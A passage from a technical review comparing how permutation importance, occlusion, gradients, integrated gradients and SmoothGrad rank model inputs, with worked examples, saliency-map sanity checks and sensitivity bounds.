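Campolongo and colleagues compared the absolute version with the total index, expressed as a share of the output's variance, on a test function with nine inputs in three groups. They moved each group's inputs together and used ten paths. In the easiest case, the total indices were 0.995, 0.010 and 0.001, and the group scores were 7.9, 1.1 and 0.7. The scores ranked the groups correctly but made the second look far more important than it is, partly because the total index squares the changes in output. In the hardest case, each group mixed strong and weak inputs, the total indices were 0.436, 0.429 and 0.393, and the method put the last two groups in the wrong order. The method seems well suited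 to discarding inputs that hardly matter, but less suited to ranking inputs of similar importance.

### Occlusion and its baseline value

Occlusion replaces an input with a fixed baseline value, so the size of the change differs from case to case. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for deep neural networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) studies the simplest version, which sets one input at a time to zero and records the fall in the output. This fall equals the input's value times the output's average slope as that input moves to zero. An earlier version slid a grey patch across a photograph and recorded the predicted probability of the correct class at each position. The size of the patch affects the result, and in one example from the 2017 paper, only larger patches picked out the main subject of the picture.

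Most networks have no way to leave an input out, so the baseline that stands in for a missing input has to be a value the input could really take. For a linear model, the occlusion score is the coefficient times the input's distance from the baseline. In the electricity example, setting the number of people to zero changes the prediction by 7.5. Setting the temperature to zero changes it by 5 in Celsius and by 13.9 in Fahrenheit, so temperature ranks below the number of people in Celsius but above it in Fahrenheit. An input that already equals the baseline always scores zero, as a black pixel does when the baseline is black.

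Ancona and colleagues defend replacing an input with zero by arguing that a network's output is often close to zero when all its inputs are, but they concede that the choice is arbitrary. In their experiments on handwritten digits, the background was −1 and the pen strokes were 1, so "removing" a pixel by setting it to zero turned it mid-grey.

*Evaluating Input Perturbation Methods for Interpreting CNNs and Saliency Map Comparison* (Brunke, Agrawal and George, 2021) tested several supposedly neutral baselines, the fills used to cover parts of a picture, on a network that classifies photographs: black, grey, white, a blurred copy of the picture, and the colour that the network's preprocessing turns into zero. The tests used RISE, a method that covers many random parts of the picture at once and averages the results. For one photograph of a bird, changing the baseline moved the emphasis from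 the left wing to the feet. The examples were chosen to show disagreement, so they establish that the baseline can change the explanation but not how often it does. *Interpretability of Machine Learning Methods Applied to Neuroimaging* (2022) repeats the advice to keep altered inputs within the range of the training data. Otherwise, a drop in performance may reflect the strangeness of the patch rather than the importance of what it covers.

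### Inputs that can stand in for each other

Even a well-chosen baseline doesn't help when either of two inputs is enough. Consider

*f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂)

at *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, where the output is 1. Setting *x*₁ to zero gives min(1, 0 + 1), which is still 1. The same is true of *x*₂, so both inputs score zero. Setting both to zero removes the whole output. An auditor who read the two zeros as permission to delete both inputs would destroy the model.

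More starting points may not fix this. Suppose the two inputs always agree, with half the cases at (1, 1) and half at (0, 0). In the (1, 1) cases, setting one input to zero leaves the output at 1 because the other input is still 1. In the (0, 0) cases, the input is already zero. Occlusion therefore gives both inputs a score of zero in every case, because it only ever lowers inputs. Shuffling does better because it sometimes puts a 1 into a (0, 0) case, which wrongly raises the output to 1. If the outcome equals the inputs' shared value, each input has a permutation importance of 0.25.

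Photographs contain a lot of this redundancy. RISE gave inconsistent results for a picture of several goldfish when it left about half the picture visible at a time. Brunke and colleagues suggest that at least one fish nearly always remained in view, which kept the prediction high whichever parts were covered. The results became more consistent when only about a tenth of the picture was visible.

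Ancona and colleagues saw a similar pattern in a handwritten zero. They removed pixels in order of importance, once according to occlusion and once according to integrated gradients, a method that averages slopes along a path from the baseline. Removing the first few pixels had a larger effect under the occlusion ranking, but after about 20 removals the integrated gradients ranking had the larger effect. They attribute this to the many pixels in the empty middle of the digit, which matter little individually but a good deal together. They then removed random sets of inputs from images and film reviews, and compared the change in output with the sum of the removed inputs' individual scores. For occlusion, the correlation between the change and the sum fell steadily as the sets grew.

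They also prove that none of the methods they studied can give scores that add up correctly for sets of inputs of every size unless the model is linear, because one number per input can't describe the interactions between inputs. Testing inputs in pairs would expose the failure in min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂). This is practical with 20 inputs, which form only 190 pairs, but a photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 1.26 billion. Testing pairs would also miss three inputs that can stand in for one another.

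## What do derivatives of the output show, and when do they mislead?

The partial derivative of a model's output with respect to an input is the rate at which the output changes when that input changes slightly and the others stay fixed. An elementary effect approaches this derivative as the step Δ shrinks towards zero. For the straight-line model of maths grades, the derivative is 0.77 for every pupil. For *f* = *x*², it is 2*x*, so at *x* = 3 a step of 0.01 raises the output by about 0.06. The slope of a curved model varies from case to case, so a derivative is a local score unless it is averaged over a dataset.

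Derivatives don't require the analyst to choose a step, but they still depend on the input's units. In the household electricity model, the derivative for temperature is −0.5 per degree Celsius but −0.28 per degree Fahrenheit. Pizarroso and colleagues therefore advise normalising the inputs first. Multiplying each derivative by the input's standard deviation has the same effect.

### One backward pass

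A neural network is a chain of simple steps. The chain rule of calculus gives its derivatives by multiplying the slopes along each route from an input to the output and adding up the routes. Consider a tiny network with two inputs and two hidden units of a common type called ReLU, which return zero whenever their weighted sum is negative:

- *h*₁ = max(0, 2*x*₁ + *x*₂)
- *h*₂ = max(0, *x*₁ − 3*x*₂)
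- output = 3*h*₁ + *h*₂

At *x*₁ = *x*₂ = 1, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Run the network forwards. The weighted sums are 3 and −2, so *h*₁ = 3, *h*₂ = 0 and the output is 9.
2. Start from the output and work backwards. The output has a slope of 3 in *h*₁ and 1 in *h*₂.
3. Pass these slopes back through the hidden units. The slope of 3 survives because *h*₁ is active. The slope of 1 becomes 0, since a tiny change to a sum of −2 leaves *h*₂ at zero.
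4. Multiply by the weights and add up the routes. The derivative is 3 × 2 + 0 × 1 = 6 for *x*₁ and 3 × 1 + 0 × (−3) = 3 for *x*₂.

One backward pass computes the derivatives of the output with respect to all the inputs. Kucherenko and Iooss (2014) state in *Derivative based global sensitivity measures* that this takes at most four to six times as much computation as running the model once, however many inputs there are. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 input values, and occluding them one at a time would take that many runs. Neural network software already includes the backward pass, because training uses it to find how the loss depends on the weights.

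Researchers were applying derivatives to small networks by the 1990s, and the comparison by Gevrey and colleagues includes them as the "partial derivatives" method. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied them to photographs. They took the derivative of the network's raw score for a class (before its conversion to a probability) with respect to every pixel, ignored the sign, and kept the largest value among the three colour channels. The resulting picture, a saliency map, is brightest where a small change to a pixel would change the score most.

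To test whether such maps locate objects, they combined the maps with a method that outlines regions of similar colour and entered the result in a competition. Its error rate was 46.4%, compared with 29.9% for the winner, which had trained on the objects' locations. Their network had learned only from image labels, so the derivatives clearly carry some information about where an object is, though the colour method also contributed to the result.

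### Signed, absolute and squared averages

There are several ways to turn local slopes into a global score. Pizarroso and colleagues trained a small network on simulated data in which the outcome was *x*₁² − 0.5*x*₂ plus a little noise. A third input was irrelevant, and all three followed a standard normal distribution. For the true function, the derivative is 2*x*₁ for the first input and −0.5 for the second, which gives these averages:

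| Average of the derivative | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signed | 0 | −0.5 | *x*₂ |
| Absolute | 1.6 | 0.5 | *x*₁ |
| Squared | 4 | 0.25 | *x*₁ |

The signed average misses *x*₁ because the positive and negative slopes cancel. Pizarroso and colleagues look at the standard deviation as well as the mean, as Morris advised for elementary effects. The standard deviation was about 2 for *x*₁ and near zero for the other two inputs, which distinguishes *x*₁ from the irrelevant input.

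The same cancellation can happen with real data. In a network that Pizarroso and colleagues trained on daily electricity demand in Madrid, the derivative for temperature was negative in winter, when warmer days need less heating, and positive in summer, when they need more cooling. A signed average over the year would understate how much the predictions depend on temperature.

The mean square has a mathematical link to the total index. Kucherenko and Iooss give a theorem for independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1:

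total index ≤ (mean squared derivative) / π²

A small mean square therefore guarantees a small total index, so inputs can be discarded safely with little computation. For a linear model, the bound is 0.101*b*², close to the true value of *b*²/12, or 0.083*b*².

But a large mean squared derivative does not guarantee that an input is important. Suppose *f* = *x*₁ + 0.05 sin(40π*x*₂), so that *x*₂ adds a fast, shallow ripple. The mean squared derivative is 1 for *x*₁ and about 20 for *x*₂, although the total index of *x*₁ is 67 times that of *x*₂. The ripple is steep but never moves the output by more than 0.1. Kucherenko and Iooss conclude that mean squared derivatives and total indices give similar rankings only for linear or nearly linear models.

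Averages can also hide an input that matters only in rare cases. Suppose one input has a slope of 10 in 1% of cases and zero elsewhere, and another has a slope of 0.5 everywhere. The mean absolute derivatives are 0.1 and 0.5, so the steady input ranks first. The mean squares are 1 and 0.25, which reverses the order. If the steep cases make up only 0.1% of the data, the steady input ranks first by mean square too. *Metric Tools for Sensitivity Analysis with Applications to Neural Networks* (2023) warns of this problem and recommends examining the whole distribution of derivatives.

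### Slopes and contributions

An input with a steep slope may contribute little to a particular prediction. Ancona and colleagues illustrate this with a model of an investor's capital in ten years:

*C* = 1.05*x*₁ + 10*x*₂

The investor puts $100,000 into *x*₁ and $1,000 into *x*₂. The derivatives are 1.05 and 10, so *x*₂ ranks first. Multiplying each derivative by the amount invested gives $105,000 and $10,000, which puts *x*₁ first. (The paper prints the second figure as $1,000, but its total of $115,000 requires $10,000.) The derivatives show where an extra dollar would add most to the return, while the products show how much each investment contributed to the $115,000.

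The accountant's method is called gradient times input. Both the derivatives and the products are local scores in the sense used so far, because each concerns a single prediction, although Ancona and colleagues call the derivatives "local" and the products "global". For a linear model, gradient times input equals occlusion with a baseline of zero.

In other models, the product of gradient and input is an approximation. Koenen and Wright (2023), in *Interpreting Deep Neural Networks with the Package innsight*, explain that it extends the tangent line at the current input to zero, which is accurate only if the function is nearly straight over that distance. Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that the products add up exactly to the output in a ReLU network without constant terms (biases). Practical networks have biases in nearly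 every unit, and these account for part of the output.

Like occlusion with a baseline of zero, gradient times input gives a score of zero to any input that is already zero. *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a network that correctly recognises a black ball on a white background. If black has the value 0, the gradient-times-input map can never highlight the ball.

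### Saturation

A function can depend heavily on an input and still be almost flat at the point of interest. Take

*f* = 1/(1 + exp(−10*x*))

which climbs from nearly 0 to nearly 1 as *x* passes through zero. At *x* = 1, the output is 0.99995 and the derivative is about 0.00045. Judged by that slope, moving *x* to −1 should lower the output by about 0.0009. It actually lowers it by 0.9999, about 1,100 times as much. Multiplying the derivative by the input doesn't help, since the input is 1.

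At *x* = 0, by contrast, the derivative of 2.5 overstates the effect of moving *x* from 0 to 1, which raises the output by only 0.5.

This problem, called saturation, is likely when a classifier is very confident, because its output probability has almost levelled off. The derivative is correct for tiny changes and misleads only someone who uses it to predict what would happen if the input were absent or very different.

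Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed integrated gradients to deal with saturation. The method moves all the inputs together in a straight line from a baseline to their actual values, and averages the derivatives along the way:

score of input *j* = (actual value − baseline value) × (average derivative along the line)

With a baseline of −1, the average slope of *f* is just under 0.5 and the distance is 2, so the score is 0.9999, the whole change in *f*. In general, the scores of all the inputs add up to the output at the actual values minus the output at the baseline, a property called completeness.

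Completeness also provides a check on the calculation. Software averages the derivative over a finite number of points, and using too few can miss a steep stretch. Here, two evenly placed points, at −0.5 and 0.5, give a score of 0.13, whereas 20 points give 0.9999. Sundararajan and colleagues say that 20 to 300 evaluations are usual.

### The choice of baseline

The score depends on where the line starts. For the same function at *x* = 1:

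| Baseline | Score |
|---|---|
| −1 | 0.9999 |
| 0 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.007 |
| 1 | 0 |

With a single input, integrated gradients equals occlusion with the same baseline. The two can differ when the change in output is divided among several inputs. For *f* = min(1, *x*₁ + *x*₂) at (1, 1), occlusion with zeros gives both inputs a score of 0. On the line from (0, 0) to (1, 1), both slopes are 1 for the first half and 0 for the second, so integrated gradients gives each input a score of ½. It therefore detects inputs that can substitute for each other, which neither occlusion nor the derivative at (1, 1) does.

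There is no single correct way to divide the change in output among the inputs. For *f* = min(*x*₁, *x*₂) with a baseline of zero and inputs of 1 and 3, integrated gradients assigns the whole change to *x*₁, since *x*₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input. Shapley values give ½ to each. Sundararajan and colleagues called a preference between these answers "somewhat subjective", but argued that a short list of desirable properties singles out integrated gradients. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) reports that later papers found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and proves new versions from other sets of properties.

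Srinivas and Fleuret show that integrated gradients can rank inputs differently at two points where the slopes are the same. Their function is *x*₁ + 3*x*₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3*x*₁ + *x*₂ when both are above 1. With a baseline of (0, 0), the scores for *x*₁ and *x*₂ are 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), but 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The output is three times as sensitive to *x*₁ as to *x*₂ at both points, but the scores also include the part of the path from the baseline where *x*₂ has the steeper slope. They find this result counter-intuitive. They also prove that, in general, a method that gives each input one score cannot both account for the output and depend only on the linear piece that the case falls in.

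Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline at which the output is close to zero, such as a black image for a photograph. A variant called expected gradients draws many baselines from the data and averages the results. Its scores add up to the difference between the output and the average output over those baselines. This seems a more natural comparison for tabular data, where a row of zeros may not describe any real person.

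### A constant shift of the inputs

In *The (Un)reliability of Saliency Methods*, Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues (2017) changed some saliency maps without changing the network's predictions. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits, with pixel values from 0 for the background to 1 for the strokes. They then subtracted 1 from every pixel and adjusted the constants in the network's first layer to compensate. The resulting network has the same weights and derivatives as the original and makes the same prediction for every digit.

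Gradient times input gave different maps for the two networks because it multiplies by the pixel's value, so a pixel with value 0 always scores 0. In the original coding the background is 0, so only the strokes can get a nonzero score. After the shift, the background is −1 and full strokes are 0, so the background can get a nonzero score but the brightest strokes can't. The researchers could also make a cat appear in the map of a digit by using an image of a cat as the shift.

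The map from integrated gradients with a baseline of zero also changed. With the baseline set to the darkest value in the data, the map stayed the same after the uniform shift but changed after a chequered one. Shifting the baseline image by the same pattern as the data would have kept the scores the same, because the formula uses only the distance from the baseline. The result is therefore best read as a warning against treating zero as "absent" when zero is only a coding convention.

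Derivatives themselves don't have this problem, and they stay the same however a network is rewritten, as long as its function is unchanged for every input. Derivatives with respect to the weights, which engineers use to decide which parts of a network to remove, can change under such a rewriting. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) tests whether these decisions stay the same when the weights change but the function doesn't, and describes the constant shift as the closest precedent.

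### Noisy derivatives and flat models

Saliency maps of deep networks often look like scattered dots. Smilkov and colleagues gradually changed a photograph into a copy that a person couldn't tell from the original. The network classified every image along the way correctly, but the derivatives for a single pixel fluctuated sharply. A ranking of pixels by derivative can therefore differ between two pictures that look the same.

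Depth may be part of the cause. In *The Shattered Gradients Problem*, Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues (2017) found that in networks with random starting weights, the correlation between the derivatives at two typical inputs halves with every layer, falling below one ten-millionth after 24 layers. Skip connections, which let signals bypass layers, slow the decline considerably. Balduzzi and colleagues expect the effect to weaken as a network learns. Because these results apply before training, they don't show how much of the noise in a trained network comes from this effect.

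Smilkov and colleagues' remedy, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to many copies of the input and averages the derivatives. They found that noise with a standard deviation of 10% to 20% of the input's range gave the clearest maps, with little visible improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the maps by eye because nobody knew what the correct map was, and a clearer map may still misrepresent the network.

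Averaging over a neighbourhood also eases saturation slightly. For the steep curve above at *x* = 1, noise with a standard deviation of 0.4 raises the average slope from 0.00045 to about 0.07, far below the average of 0.5 between −1 and 1. Wider noise would sample more of the steep part of the curve, but it would also produce more impossible values, such as pixels brighter than white. *AdaptGrad* (2024) identifies these out-of-range samples as a source of noise in SmoothGrad's maps.

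The noise affects more than appearance. When Ancona and colleagues tested a large image classifier, all the gradient-based methods they studied poorly predicted whether removing pixels would raise or lower the output.

Accurate predictions don't guarantee accurate derivatives, so Pizarroso and colleagues are too optimistic when they suggest that networks of any structure will have the same derivatives as long as they predict precisely enough. Adding 0.01 sin(1000*x*) to a model changes no prediction by more than 0.01, but it can change the slope by as much as 10. Accurate predictions are even weaker evidence about slopes in directions in which the data never vary.

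Decision trees have the opposite problem. Their output changes only at splits, so the derivative is zero everywhere except at a split, where it doesn't exist. In the tree that lowered the predicted default risk of applicants with incomes above £30,000, the derivative for income is zero for everyone who doesn't earn exactly £30,000. Random forests also have zero derivatives except at splits. A zero derivative in these models doesn't show whether they use an input, so the analyst has to shuffle the input or change it by a finite step.

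### Randomisation tests

A saliency map can look convincing even when it depends little on what the network has learned. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) describes two tests for this problem. The parameter test replaces the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the maps before and after. The data test trains a network on randomly shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them, then compares its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels. Both changes should alter the maps of any method that explains what a network has learned.

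Plain derivatives changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values at each ReLU unit during the backward pass, produced almost the same maps in the parameter test no matter how many layers were randomized. Its maps resembled the output of an edge detector, which uses no trained model.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. In a large image classifier, the rank correlation between signed scores before and after randomizing the network's layers fell to about zero almost as soon as the top layers were random. But the outline of a bird was still visible in the maps, and the rankings by absolute score remained similar. Both methods multiply a slope by the input's value or its distance from a baseline, so the picture affects the map. A ranking of pixels by absolute score therefore partly reflects the picture, and would partly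 remain even if the network lost everything it had learned.

Some of that similarity is legitimate. If the baseline is zero, a pixel with a value of zero doesn't differ from it and should score zero under any weights. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) objects more broadly that the task is a confounder because it influences both the trained network and the map. *Is Task-Agnostic Explainable AI a Myth?* (2023) concludes from this that failing the parameter test on one task doesn't show that a method ignores the weights in general. The network's architecture alone may produce plausible maps for that particular combination of method and task.

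Passing the tests is weak evidence too, since a map of fresh random noise would pass both. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that every method it tested that left the gradients unmodified was sensitive to random weights. It suggests that random weights may make the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier. If so, randomizing the weights could change a map greatly even if the original map was wrong.

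Researchers still use these tests in 2025 and 2026, but they draw more limited conclusions from the results. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists both the parameter test and the constant shift among its metrics. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) calls the randomisation tests necessary but not sufficient. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) notes published criticisms of randomising from the output backwards and uses the test only as a complementary diagnostic. *Playing the network backward* (2026) again found plain derivatives among the methods most sensitive to the weights, but cautions that this sensitivity doesn't make them faithful to the model.

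The result of a weight-randomisation test can also depend on how one compares the maps. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) randomised all the weights of an image classifier that produces its own importance map. The maps before and after had a cosine similarity of 0.963, where 1 means identical up to scale, so the map appeared to have barely changed. But the top tenth of image patches overlapped by only 0.109, about the 0.10 expected by chance. The overlap is the more relevant figure for anyone who wants a ranking.

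A common alternative is to remove the highest-scoring pixels and measure how far the output falls. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast MRI scans, points out that this test is sensitive to the size of the patches removed and to what replaces them, both of which also affect occlusion.

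## When do the three families give the same ranking, and when do they reverse it?

All three families rank the inputs of a linear model in the same order if the analyst first standardises the inputs, rescaling each to an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose that the model *f* = 3*x*₁ − 2*x*₂ + 0.5*x*₃ has standardised inputs and predicts perfectly. Its scores, with *b* for the coefficient, are:

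| Score | Formula | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, squared error | 2*b*² | 18 | 8 | 0.5 |
| Size of the change for a step of 0.1 | 0.1 × \|*b*\| | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Size of the derivative | \|*b*\| | 3 | 2 | 0.5 |

The order is the same in every row, but the proportions differ because permutation importance squares the coefficients. *Measuring Variable Importance via Accumulated Local Effects* (Zhu and Apley, 2025) shows that for standard normal inputs, the average squared Shapley value is *b*² if the fill-in values ignore correlations, so that score gives the same order too.

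If the inputs aren't standardised, gradient and permutation rankings can differ even for a linear model. In the household electricity model, the absolute derivatives are 0.5 for temperature and 3 for the number of people. If that model predicts perfectly, the permutation scores are 32 for temperature and 26 for the number of people, so temperature ranks first because it varies much more.

With a baseline of 0, an input's occlusion score for one case is its coefficient *b* times its value, so the average absolute score depends on the shape of the input's distribution. The average absolute value of a standardised input is 0.80 if it follows a bell curve, but 0.20 if it is a yes-or-no input with 1% "yes" answers. A coefficient of 3 on the rare input therefore scores 0.60, less than the 0.80 for a coefficient of 1 on the bell-curve input. Averaging the squared scores instead gives *b*² for both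 inputs, so the one with the larger coefficient ranks first again.

Some trained networks are close enough to linear for the methods to agree. Ancona and colleagues found that occlusion and all the gradient-based methods they tested were equivalent on a very shallow network that classified film reviews. In that network, each word contributed almost independently of its context.

### Identities that connect the scores

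For a smooth model, the three scores are different averages of the same slopes. The simplest link is between a small step and the derivative:

(average size of the change in output) / (step) → average size of the derivative, as the step shrinks to zero

*Derivative based global sensitivity measures and their link with global sensitivity indices* (Sobol’ and Kucherenko, 2009) proves this for functions with a bounded second derivative, which limits how quickly the slope can change.

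Occlusion to zero moves the input a longer distance. By the fundamental theorem of calculus, the output falls by the input's value times the average derivative between zero and that value. For *f* = *x*² at *x* = 3, the average derivative is 3, so the output falls by 9. Gradient times input uses the derivative at *x* = 3, which is 6, and gives 18.

Shuffling a feature replaces its value *x* with another case's value *x*′, which changes the output by (*x*′ − *x*) times the average slope between the two values. For a perfect predictor under squared error, permutation importance is the average square of that change. The derivative therefore gives the function's slope at a single point, while a perturbation gives its change over a distance the analyst chooses and a shuffle gives its change over the random distance between two cases.

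### One model with three rankings

These distances matter when the slopes vary. Consider three independent inputs, each spread evenly between −1 and 1, and a model that predicts perfectly:

*f* = *x*₁ + 0.1 sin(50π*x*₂) + 2 × [*x*₃ above 0]

The bracket equals 1 when *x*₃ is above 0 and 0 otherwise. The first term is a straight line, the second is a shallow ripple and the third is a jump.

| Score | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ | Order |
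|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation importance, squared error | 0.667 | 0.01 | 2 | *x*₃, *x*₁, *x*₂ |
| Mean absolute derivative | 1 | 10 | 0 | *x*₂, *x*₁, *x*₃ |
| Mean absolute change, step of 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.127 | 0.02 | *x*₂, then a tie |
| Mean absolute change, step of 0.04 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.04 | a tie, then *x*₂ |

The steps can move an input slightly past 1. *Correlation and variable importance in random forests* shows that when a model is a sum of separate terms, an input's permutation score is twice the variance of its own term. The variances here are 1/3, 0.005 and 1.

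The ripple completes 50 waves across the range of *x*₂, so it is steep almost everywhere. Its absolute slope averages 10 and peaks at 15.7, so *x*₂ ranks first by derivative. Shuffling moves *x*₂ by 0.67 on average, more than 16 wavelengths, but changes the output by at most 0.2, so *x*₂ ranks last by permutation.

The ranking of *x*₃ reverses because its term is flat on both sides of the jump, so the derivative is zero wherever it exists. Shuffling *x*₃ moves half of the cases across the jump and changes the output by 2 in each of them, so the average squared change is ½ × 4 = 2.

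The two step sizes give different rankings because 0.02 is half a wavelength of the ripple and 0.04 is a full one. A step of 0.02 takes the ripple from any height to its mirror image, such as from a peak to a trough. A step of 0.04, or any multiple of it, returns the ripple to the same height, so the change is always zero. The average change in the ripple never exceeds 0.127, so *x*₂ also comes last for every step longer than 0.127.

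The tie between *x*₁ and *x*₃ shows where the first identity fails. A step of 0.02 moves 1% of cases across the jump, and each of those changes by 2, so the average change is 0.02. Halving the step halves the share of cases that cross, so the average change divided by the step stays at 1 however small the step is, but the average derivative is 0. The theorem doesn't cover this case because a function with a jump doesn't have a bounded second derivative.

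For tree-based models, which have many such jumps, *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions* (2022) recommends finite steps and uses the spread of the resulting changes in prediction to see what fraction of cases crossed a jump. *Regression Trees Know Calculus* (2024) instead takes the difference between the average outcomes on the two sides of a tree's split and divides it by an amount proportional to the width of the region. With this method, a tree that split *x*₃ at 0 would give *x*₃ a clearly positive slope.

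Squaring the changes also breaks the tie, because it gives a few large changes more weight than many small ones. For a step of 0.02, the mean squared changes are 0.0004, 0.02 and 0.04, so *x*₃ ranks first, as it does for permutation importance.

If the aim is to match the total index, Morris's elementary effects do better than derivative-based measures in this example. With four levels, the mean absolute elementary effects are 2, 0.13 and 3, which gives the same ranking as permutation. The long step misses the steepness of the ripple, but that steepness has almost no effect on the variance of the output. Kucherenko and Iooss consider it a drawback of elementary effects that the long step cannot properly capture effects much shorter than itself, and they call derivative-based measures much more accurate.

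### The same reversal in a single prediction

The local scores can disagree just as much. For a case with *x*₁ = 0.5, *x*₂ = 0.04 and *x*₃ = 0.5:

| Score | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivative | 1 | 15.7 | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 0.5 | 0.63 | 0 |
| Occlusion to zero | 0.5 | 0 | 2 |

The ripple completes one wave between 0 and 0.04, so its average slope is zero even though it is steepest at 0.04. Occlusion therefore gives *x*₂ a score of zero. For *x*₃, the occlusion identity fails because the slopes along the way are zero but the output falls by 2. Integrated gradients with a baseline of zero fails for the same reason. Its scores add up to 0.5, while the output differs from the baseline output by 2.5, so an analyst who ran the completeness check would see the discrepancy.

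Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022) describe such disagreements in general terms in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*. They show that eight common local methods, including occlusion, plain derivatives and integrated gradients, all fit a linear model to the real one in a neighbourhood of the case, but that the neighbourhoods differ. They also prove that a linear explanation that is accurate in one neighbourhood must fail in another unless the real model is linear. They do this by finding an input where the explanation fails and building a neighbourhood around it, so the theorem alone doesn't show that the failure would matter in practice. It could easily matter in the ripple example, because an ordinary analysis gives no reason to prefer a step of 0.02 to one of 0.04.

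The size of the neighbourhood can matter more than whether a method uses derivatives or perturbations. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) compares SmoothGrad with C-LIME, which fits a line to the model's outputs at noisy copies of a case. With the same Gaussian noise, the two give the same scores on average. At *x*₂ = 0.04, noise with a standard deviation of only 0.02 would reduce the ripple's slope from 15.7 to about 0.11 under either method, so *x*₂ would rank below *x*₁.

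The equivalence doesn't hold for a function with jumps, however, because the proof relies on a lemma that assumes there are none. At *x*₃ = 0.01 with the same noise, C-LIME fits a slope of about 35, while SmoothGrad returns zero because the gradients it averages are zero.

### A bound on the total index

The inequality that limits the total index by the mean squared derivative comes from Sobol’ and Kucherenko, who proved it for smooth functions of independent inputs spread evenly between 0 and 1. For a range of width *w*, it becomes

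total index ≤ (*w*² / π²) × (mean squared derivative)

The proof has three steps:

1. Subtract from *f* its average over input *j*. The remainder averages zero along that input, and its mean square is the total index.
2. Apply a classical inequality: on a range of width 1, the mean square of a smooth function that averages zero is at most 1/π² times its mean squared slope. A function can't stray far from its average without sloping.
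3. Average both sides over the other inputs.

The bound is exact for half a wave of a sine curve, running from trough to peak across the range. In the worked example, *w* is 2 and the multiplier is 4/π², or 0.405:

| | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | *x*₃ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared derivative | 1 | 123.4 | 0 |
| Bound | 0.405 | 50 | does not apply |
| Total index | 0.333 | 0.005 | 1 |

For *x*₂, the bound is too high by a factor of 10,000, because the ripple has 100 half-waves across the range and the bound for a sine curve with *m* half-waves is *m*² times too high. A bound of 50 is also useless because the variance of the whole output is only 1.34. For *x*₃, the formula would give 0, although the true index is 1. Screening this model's inputs with the formula would keep the ripple and discard the most important input.

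A loose bound doesn't necessarily produce a wrong ranking. Sobol’ and Kucherenko examine a standard test function that multiplies together one V-shaped term for each input. The bound is about 4.9 times the total index for every input, so the two rankings agree exactly. Trouble starts when the bound is looser for some inputs than for others. Their counterexample, with four inputs between 0 and 1, is a smooth polynomial:

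*f* = (*x*₁ − ½) + (*x*₂ − ½) + (*x*₃ − ½) + (*x*₄ − ½) + 50(*x*₁ − ½)(*x*₂ − ½)⁵

The first two inputs have equal total indices, each 28.9% of the output's variance. But the mean squared derivative is 3.26 for *x*₂ and 1.22 for *x*₁, because the fifth power is flat in the middle of the range and steep at the edges. The value for *x*₂ is larger than those of the other three inputs combined. If the coefficient of *x*₃ is raised from 1 to 1.2, the two measures rank *x*₂ and *x*₃ in opposite orders. The unnormalized total index of *x*₃ becomes 0.120, above the 0.102 of *x*₂, while its mean squared derivative is only 1.44.

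The multiplier also depends on how each input is distributed. Kucherenko and Iooss list the best possible values as the variance for a normal input and four times the variance for an exponential one. In a linear model with a coefficient of 1.5 on a normal input and 1 on an exponential input, both with a variance of 1, the total indices are 2.25 and 1, but the bounds are 2.25 and 4. Sorting the inputs by their bounds would therefore reverse the order, even though the model is linear. *On one dimensional weighted Poincare inequalities for Global Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) notes that no finite multiplier exists for some heavy-tailed distributions, and it develops weighted versions of the inequality instead.

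### When the slopes settle the order

The rankings can also agree for a curved model if the slopes don't vary too much. Sobol’ and Kucherenko prove that if the size of the slope in a standardised input always lies between *c* and *C*, its total index lies between *c*² and *C*². Suppose one input's slopes have sizes between 2 and 3, and another's between 0.5 and 1.5. The first input's total index is then at least 4 and the second's is at most 2.25, so the first ranks higher. It also ranks higher by mean absolute derivative, and by perturbation with any step size shared by both inputs. If the model predicts perfectly, permutation importance under squared error is twice the total index, so it gives the same order.

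This condition is sufficient but demanding. Any curve that rises in one place and falls in another has a slope of zero somewhere in between, which makes *c* zero. The analyst also needs to know the slopes everywhere, which may not be possible from a sample of cases. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (2025) proves that if the model could be a polynomial of any degree, its value and gradient at one case don't help determine which side of a decision boundary other cases fall on, because some polynomial matches both and still takes any chosen values at any finite set of other points. The gradient is informative about other cases if the analyst knows in advance that the model's gradients are smooth and bounded.

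## What happens to each ranking when inputs are correlated?

When the outcome equals the shared reading of two thermometers that always agree, *x*₁ and *x*₂, many models predict it perfectly, but they can rank the two inputs differently. If the reading has a variance of 1, three of these models score as follows:

| Model | Permutation importance of *x*₁ and *x*₂ | Derivatives for *x*₁ and *x*₂ |
|---|---|---|
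| *x*₁ | 2 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
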